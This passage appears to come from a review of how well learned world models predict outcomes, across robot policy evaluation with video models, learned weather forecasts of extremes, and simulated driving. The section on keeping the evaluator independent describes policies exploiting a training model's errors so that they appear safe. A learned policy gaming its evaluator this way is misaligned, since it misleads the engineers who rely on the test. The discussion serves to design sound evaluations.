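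The correlation between predicted and real success across these changes was an encouraging 0.86, but with only four kinds of change, unrelated numbers would give a correlation at least that high about 7% of the time. Choromanski and colleagues also compared five policies under each kind of change. The predictions were most informative for backgrounds and toys. With new objects, all the policies did badly, so there were smaller differences between them to predict. The videos also suggested that some failures happened because the robot reached for a more familiar object. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, for example, it reached for a banana.

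The team then used the system to search for unsafe behaviour. They generated scenes containing a hazard and kept those where the danger depended on both the image and the instruction. In one video, the robot touched a person's hand after being told "Quick, grab the red block!" In another, it closed a laptop on a pair of scissors. The same behaviour occurred when the team recreated the scenes with props.

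Searching for dangers is a good use for an imperfect model, because engineers can confirm each suspected danger with a careful real test. Finding no danger in the model would be much weaker evidence, since the model may fail to show a danger that exists. The published results are examples, so they don't establish what share of real dangers such a search would find.

Other groups have built similar evaluators. WorldGym starts from real images, runs a policy many times in a video model and uses a vision-language model to score the results. Choromanski and colleagues cite WorldGym and Ctrl-World as evidence that video models can predict both relative and absolute success on familiar tasks. WorldGym's support is only partly independent, because Sherry Yang is an author of both WorldGym and the Veo evaluation. In a separate test, WorldOracle, Ctrl-World had the lowest outcome score on the episodes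 recorded from a policy. Duan and colleagues had adapted it from a different, single-arm robot, so this doesn't contradict its original results, but it suggests that success on one robot may not carry over to another.

### Why a correct ranking is not enough

A world model can rank policies perfectly and still get every failure rate wrong. Suppose three policies spill on 2%, 4% and 8% of real carries, and the model predicts 0.5%, 1% and 2%. Each prediction is a quarter of the real rate, so the ranking is right and the correlation is exactly 1. An engineer who only wants the best policy will choose correctly. But if the rule allows spills on at most 1% of carries, the first two policies meet the limit in the model's predictions, although all three break it on the real robot.

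The difference matters more as the robot does more work. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) point out in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 movements. In the cup example, the best policy would spill 200 times in 10,000 carries, but the model predicts 50.

The Veo model erred in the opposite direction and underestimated success. A policy with a real success rate of 95% and a predicted rate of 70% would fail a requirement of 90%, so a good policy would be wasted. Underestimating success doesn't guarantee safety either, because a model can do so on average and still miss a particular danger. Objects that vanish or appear from nowhere can cause many false failures, while missed grasps that look successful hide real failures.

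Choromanski and colleagues measure errors in ranking with the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). If $R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$, then

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{j}\ |R_i - R_j|\; v_{ij}$$

where $v_{ij}$ is 1 if the model puts policies $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. A value of zero means a perfect ranking. Swapping two nearly equal policies costs little, which is sensible when choosing between them.

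But this also makes the measure hard to interpret when failures are rare. If the model ranked the three cup policies in reverse order, the largest violations would be 6, 4 and 6 percentage points, giving an MMRV of about 0.053. In the Veo evaluation, the ranking of the four kinds of change had an MMRV of 0.06, which Choromanski and colleagues present as a good result. Whether such a value is good depends on how far apart the real rates are.

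An engineer could correct the predicted rates by comparing some of them with real trials. In the example, multiplying every prediction by four would be enough. But 200 real carries with the best policy would produce only about four spills, so any estimate of the factor would be very uncertain. The factor would also have to stay the same for new policies and conditions.

Rare failures are also hard to measure with real trials. If a policy completes 80 carries without a spill, its true spill rate could still be as high as 3.7%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 carries without a spill. The number of trials needed is a strong reason to want a simulator, but checking that the simulator's rates are correct also takes many real trials. In their evaluation protocol, Wang and colleagues ask for both rank correlation and calibration against real outcomes.

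### Benchmarks that turn predictions into actions

Most benchmarks do not test whether a prediction is useful for acting. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 160 benchmarks for robots, other embodied agents and world models, published from 2017 to 2026. Of these, 113 run a policy and measure whether it completes a task. Another 43, including the physics benchmarks Physics-IQ and WorldModelBench, score predictions or generated videos without acting on them.

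Only four of the benchmarks convert a prediction into actions and score what those actions achieve: WorldSimBench, World-in-World, RoboWM-Bench and WorldArena. Even these do not necessarily use a real robot. According to Duan and colleagues, RoboWM-Bench extracts actions from generated videos and replays them in a simulated copy of a real scene, while WorldArena also tests usefulness in a simulator.

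WorldOracle compares predictions with real results, but no robot acts on the predictions. A model might do well on this kind of test and badly on one where a robot does act on them, or the reverse. For example, a blurred forecast matches the real result poorly, but a planner can still use it to pick the right movement if it shows which movement spills water.

Jena and colleagues also found 11 benchmarks that compare a policy that uses a world model with one that maps observations directly to actions, under the same conditions. None of the four benchmarks that turn predictions into actions reports this comparison separately for different abilities, such as remembering hidden objects or completing long tasks. Jena and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks cannot yet establish whether world models make robots better. Their catalogue favours recent English-language work, and a looser definition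 would count more benchmarks as partial comparisons, but they expect their overall findings to stay the same.

For a safety check, the equivalent comparison would be to run the same arm with and without the check and count spills and unfinished carries. Seo and colleagues made this kind of comparison for their filter on simulated blocks. High prediction scores cannot replace this trial, because they don't measure whether the check stops the arm in time or how often it stops a safe carry.

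### Keeping the evaluator independent

Wang and colleagues argue that testing in the world model a policy trained in is not enough to certify the policy, which can learn to exploit that model's errors.

Suppose there are 100 ways to carry a cup, and each actually spills 10% of the time. The model wrongly predicts that five of them never spill. Training picks one of those five because they appear to spill least, and testing the policy in the same model then shows no spills. A second model that is independently wrong about five ways would miss the problem only 5% of the time, but one that is wrong about the same five would miss it every time.

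Using a different network is therefore not enough if both learned from the same recordings. CheckVLA, a system in Wang and colleagues' survey, checks a policy's planned movements with a separately trained world model whose parameters stay fixed during the check. Fixing the parameters stops the checker from changing along with the policy, but the two may still have the same gaps in their training data.

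Some systems update the policy and the world model together, so that each provides training data for the other. Wang and colleagues warn that this makes improvements hard to interpret. The model's predictions may seem to improve only because the policy has learned to avoid situations where they are poor. A fixed set of test cases can reveal this, because it still includes those situations after the policy stops visiting them.

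The policies in the Veo evaluation learned from human demonstrations, so their training could not have exploited errors in the video model. Later policies could exploit those errors if the developers trained them in Veo or repeatedly kept whichever version scored best there. WorldOracle has a similar weakness, because developers can tune their models to its public recordings. An engineer who relies on either test would need some carries by a real robot that nobody used to train or choose the policy, the world model or the judge.

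## Evidence from weather forecasting and driving

Robot trials seldom include more than a few hundred attempts, which is too few to measure how often a model misses a rare failure. Weather forecasting provides much more evidence. Learned models produce forecasts every day, and forecasters can compare each forecast with the weather that followed and with the output of physics-based models. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) now runs a learned system, AIFS, as well as its physics-based one.

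These weather models test only the predictive half of a world model. They estimate $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t)$, without an action $a_t$, because forecasters don't control the weather. No planner searches their predictions for favourable errors, so there is no policy-induced shift. A model that predicts well in unfamiliar conditions might still fail if a planner relied on it.

Developers train most of these models on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physical model. A typical network predicts the atmosphere 6 or 12 hours ahead, then takes its own prediction as the next input, as in any rollout. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 73 studies, reports that GraphCast beat HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, on 90% of 1,380 measures. GenCast, which produces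 a set of possible forecasts called an ensemble, beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 measures. These results are based largely on averages over the whole globe and every test day, so a model can score very well and still miss the most dangerous storms.

### Training without strong storms

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, removed strong storms from the training data of FourCastNet, an early learned weather model. They retrained it on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015, leaving out all times when the sea-level pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa). Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so this removed roughly all tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, along with a quarter of the data. For comparison, they trained a control version after removing the same amount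 of data at random from times without such storms.

Sun and colleagues trained each version five times from different random weights. They tested the models on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, with pressures below 970 hPa in ERA5, using 51 slightly different starting conditions for each storm.

The control and the model trained on all the data both forecast the storms fairly well, though they made them somewhat too weak. In forecasts from the model trained without strong storms, the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 miles per hour in a day in 2023, but every forecast from this model showed the storm weakening at first and its pressure staying above 980 hPa for five days. When a forecast started from a storm that was already stronger than any tropical storm in the training data, the model predicted that it would weaken. Kang and colleagues' video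 models made a similar error by shifting a ball's speed towards the speeds in their training data.

This error is dangerous in a warning system because the model predicts a moderate storm when a devastating one is coming, with no sign that the forecast is wrong. Routine tests would not have revealed the problem, because the model trained without strong storms was about as accurate as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and even the paths of the strongest ones.

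Its training data still contained many pressures below 988 hPa, from storms outside the tropics, but these did not help. Tropical cyclones are driven by heat from condensing water vapour, while storms at higher latitudes have a different energy source and a different relationship between pressure and wind. Checking that a value lies within the recorded range is therefore not enough, because the model also needs examples of the same physical process. Similarly, recordings of a robot swinging a hammer quickly would probably not teach a model how water behaves in a fast-moving cup.

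Removing strong storms from only one ocean basin in the training data harmed the forecasts much less. Models trained without strong storms in the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic still forecast that every test storm in the affected basin would intensify, often to pressures well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the model did about as well as the one trained on all the data. The models could apply what they had learned in one ocean to another, even though their inputs implicitly reveal the location. Similarly, a robot might benefit from recordings of spills in other kitchens if the liquid behaves the same way.

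Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a physical law. In a tropical cyclone, the wind speed $V$ around the centre approximately satisfies

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{V^2}{r} + fV$$

where $r$ is the distance from the centre, $Z$ is the height of a surface of constant pressure, $g$ is gravity and $f$ represents the effect of the Earth's rotation. Within about 200 kilometres of the centre, forecasts from the model with all the data broke this law about as badly as those from the model without strong storms. Breaking the law therefore can't be the main reason why only one of them failed, and forcing a model to obey it might not make up for the missing examples.

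The experiment used one model and one kind of extreme weather. Training all 25 networks took about 700 GPU-days, so repeating it with larger models would take a lot of computing time. Sun and colleagues expect newer models to have the same limitation because those models learn in a similar way, but did not test this.

### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested existing models on many more events. They counted a value as a record if it was more extreme than any ERA5 value from 1979 to 2017 for the same place and calendar month. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land, although a single heatwave can produce records in many neighbouring places.

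GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi mostly had smaller errors than HRES across all weather conditions, but HRES did better on all three kinds of record-breaking weather at nearly every lead time (how far ahead the forecast is made). The learned models predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. The results for 2018 were similar. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models behave as if their forecasts had a soft upper limit near the most extreme values in the training data.

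Another possible explanation is that these learned models give a single forecast and are trained to minimise squared error, which makes them predict the average of the possible outcomes. HRES instead simulates one possible outcome, which can be extreme. The comparison also selects cases by what happened, which can make even a perfect forecast of the average look bad.

Suppose the temperature on each of many days is drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 1°C, and the record is 40°C. The best forecast of the average is 38°C every day. About 2.3% of these days break the record, and on those days the forecast is 2.4°C too low on average. On days above 41°C, it is 3.3°C too low on average. The error grows with the margin by which the record is broken, as Zhang and colleagues found, even though no forecast of the average could be better.

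This objection appears in two later preprints, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) and *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026). Zhang and colleagues had partly anticipated it. They also counted false alarms while shifting all of a model's forecasts up or down by various amounts, and HRES still did better. They expected learned models that predict probabilities to have similar trouble with records, since these models learn from the same history.

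The objection also applies to the cup. A world model that predicts only the average height of the water could do so perfectly and never predict a spill. The check requires the probability that the water reaches the rim.

### Learned forecasts that give probabilities

Wessel and colleagues compared two learned ensembles, Google's WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, using temperatures over land in 2022. Like Zhang and colleagues, they took heat records from 1979 to 2017, but they used a separate record for each time of day as well as each place and month. They scored forecasts of whether a record would occur mainly with the Brier score, the average of $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability of a record and $o$ is 1 if the record occurred and 0 otherwise. Unlike an error measured only on record days, this score penalises false alarms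 as well as misses.

| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score, 3 days ahead | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Records observed for each one predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | – | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| Physics-based, with statistical correction | 14% | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| GenCast | 21% | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% | about 0.97 |

The improvements are relative to the uncorrected physics-based ensemble, and the ranges cover forecasts from 12 hours to five days ahead. The statistical correction, fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019, reduced missed records to about the level of the learned models but made the ensemble predict too many records.

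These results depend on which data count as the truth. The table uses ECMWF's operational estimate of the weather, which contains 795,818 record cases for 2022. ERA5 contains 622,799, and only 317,268 appear in both. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 instead, the learned models lost much of their advantage and had a worse Brier score for records at some lead times. Compared with measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the learned models again did better, but 50–52% of station records were still hotter than every forecast in their ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based one. Some misses are expected because a forecast describes a whole grid cell and a station measures one spot.

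Another weakness is that the records are relative to data up to 2017, while the version of WeatherNext 2 that made the 2022 forecasts learned from data up to 2021. Some of the "records" may therefore have had local precedents in its training data. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoid this problem by using records from 1979 to 2021. They also measure how far each new extreme goes beyond the old record:

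$$d = \frac{x - r}{s}$$

Here $x$ is the new value, $r$ is the old record and $s$ is the year-to-year standard deviation of that month's highest value. If the old record is 38°C and $s$ is 1.5°C, a temperature of 41°C has a depth of 2.

They compared four learned ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for forecasts two to ten days ahead. Measured against ERA5, the learned ensembles were better for heat and cold records at almost every lead time and depth. For heat, their advantage grew with depth, partly because the physics-based ensemble predicted too many deep records. For wind, their advantage shrank for deeper records and longer lead times. The forecasts were on a coarse grid, with points up to about 170 kilometres apart, so the results give little information about local gusts.

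These findings don't necessarily contradict the storm experiment, because a local record may not be new to the model. London broke its heat record in July 2022, at temperatures that are common in hotter places and therefore in the training data. The tests with one missing ocean basin suggest that a model can use training data from other regions. In the main storm experiment, the training data contained no tropical storms as strong as the test storms anywhere in the world. The heat results are good evidence that learned models can predict beyond the training data for one place, but not that they can predict beyond all of their training data. Wessel and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out limits on extrapolation, and suggest retraining the newer models with extreme events removed from the training data.

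### Cyclones, cold spells and hybrid models

The newer models are much better at predicting where a tropical cyclone will go than how strong it will be. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, on storms from 2025. It predicted location better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare. But both FGN and GenCast underestimated the strongest winds, especially in the first days, while the physics-based ensemble's average error stayed below 10%.

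The training data may be partly responsible. Cyclone winds in ERA5 are also too weak, and the models' storms still resembled those in ERA5 after further training on ECMWF's operational data. A model can therefore be wrong even about situations that are common in its training data if that data is inaccurate.

Forecasts of a storm's path can also fail when the storm behaves unusually. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone paths better than physics-based models overall but did poorly on rare sudden turns, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023.

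Learned models may find cold extremes harder to forecast than hot ones. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) examines two heatwaves and two cold spells. In forecasts five days ahead, learned models understated the cold extremes roughly two to five times as much as the hot ones. Four events are too few to settle the question, and results can differ even for a single event. Messori and colleagues describe two studies of the Texas freeze of February 2021. In one, the learned model Aurora matched an American physics-based model a day ahead but was worse by day seven. In the other, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast beat HRES at several lead times.

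Messori and colleagues report that hybrid systems, which combine learning with physics, produce some of the largest and most consistent improvements for extreme weather. Some, like the statistical correction in the table above, adjust the output of a physics-based model. NeuralGCM instead joins a conventional physical core to a learned component. But including some physics does not guarantee good predictions far outside the training data. *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (2026) reports that, in earlier experiments, NeuralGCM reproduced several expected effects of sea surfaces 1 or 2 degrees warmer, but departed from physics-based expectations at 4 degrees of warming.

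Messori and colleagues conclude that physics-based models still forecast record-breaking events better than learned ones, but they exclude preprints from their formal review, which leaves out the two studies of learned ensembles. With those studies included, the best learned ensembles now seem to forecast record heat better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, but not the peak winds of cyclones. Zhang and colleagues recommend running both kinds of model in parallel. This would also be sensible for a robot if a simple physical calculation can detect some of the dangers a learned model misses.

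### Simulated driving

Unlike a weather model, a driving simulator has to predict the results of an agent's actions. The robotaxi company Waymo uses a learned simulator based on Genie 3. A simulation can start from a recorded event and then switch to generated camera and lidar data, so Waymo can test its driving software on events that did not happen. Waymo (2026) states that the simulator can produce events that are "almost impossible to capture at scale in reality", such as a tornado or an encounter with an elephant.

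Waymo says it has driven nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles on real roads and billions of miles in virtual worlds (The Decoder, *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*). The company expects the Genie 3 simulator to help it expand into more markets (Bloomberg Law, *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout*, 2026).

These claims cover what the simulator can generate and how much Waymo uses simulation. Realistic images and high virtual mileage don't show that the simulated road users behave like real ones. To test that, engineers could replay a car's recorded actions in the simulator, as WorldOracle does for robots, and compare the other vehicles' behaviour with the recording.

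The simulator is most useful when the simulated car does something the real one didn't. If it brakes a second earlier, for example, no recording shows how the driver behind would have reacted. Engineers can look for similar cases in other recordings, which is easy for ordinary braking but hard for an encounter with an elephant. If an event happens once in 100 million miles, a fleet that has driven 200 million miles will have encountered it about twice. Simulation is most valuable for these rare events, but there is little road data to check it against.

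Generating a rare event also does not show how often it happens. Suppose the driving software crashes in 2% of simulated cases where another car runs a red light, and road data show one such case every 50,000 miles. The predicted rate is then one crash per 2.5 million miles. If the software would crash in 4% of real cases, the true rate is twice as high.

Waymo argues that Genie 3's training on a very large and varied set of videos lets the company explore "situations never directly observed by our fleet". The storm experiment partly supports this, since FourCastNet could use what it had learned from storms in other oceans. But it also suggests a limit, since training on low-pressure storms outside the tropics did not help. Videos of elephants may show how they look and walk, but not how they react to a car that brakes in front of them.

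A company could test this by withholding events from the simulator's training data. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes such a test for a generator of rainfall storms. The researchers withheld the most extreme storms and then generated 32 versions of each. For a typical withheld storm, 34.4% of the versions were within a factor of 1.25 of both its real duration and its real peak intensity. The generator received the storm's initial rainfall and an instruction to produce an extreme storm, so the test does not show that it could predict which storms would become extreme. Engineers often give driving simulators similar instructions when they want a particular rare event. They could, for example, withhold all recordings of cars driving the wrong way and compare generated cases with the real ones. If the simulator were based on Genie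 3, they would also have to check whether Genie 3's original training videos included such cases.

Public data make independent checks much easier. Wessel and colleagues could test WeatherNext 2 because its past forecasts are available, but Zhang told Physics World that some of the newest weather models from large technology companies are not public. For driving, an independent researcher would need simulated runs matched with road recordings, including cases that the developers did not use for training. If a company keeps these data private, outsiders cannot tell how often simulated runs differ from real driving, or how many road failures had already appeared in simulation.
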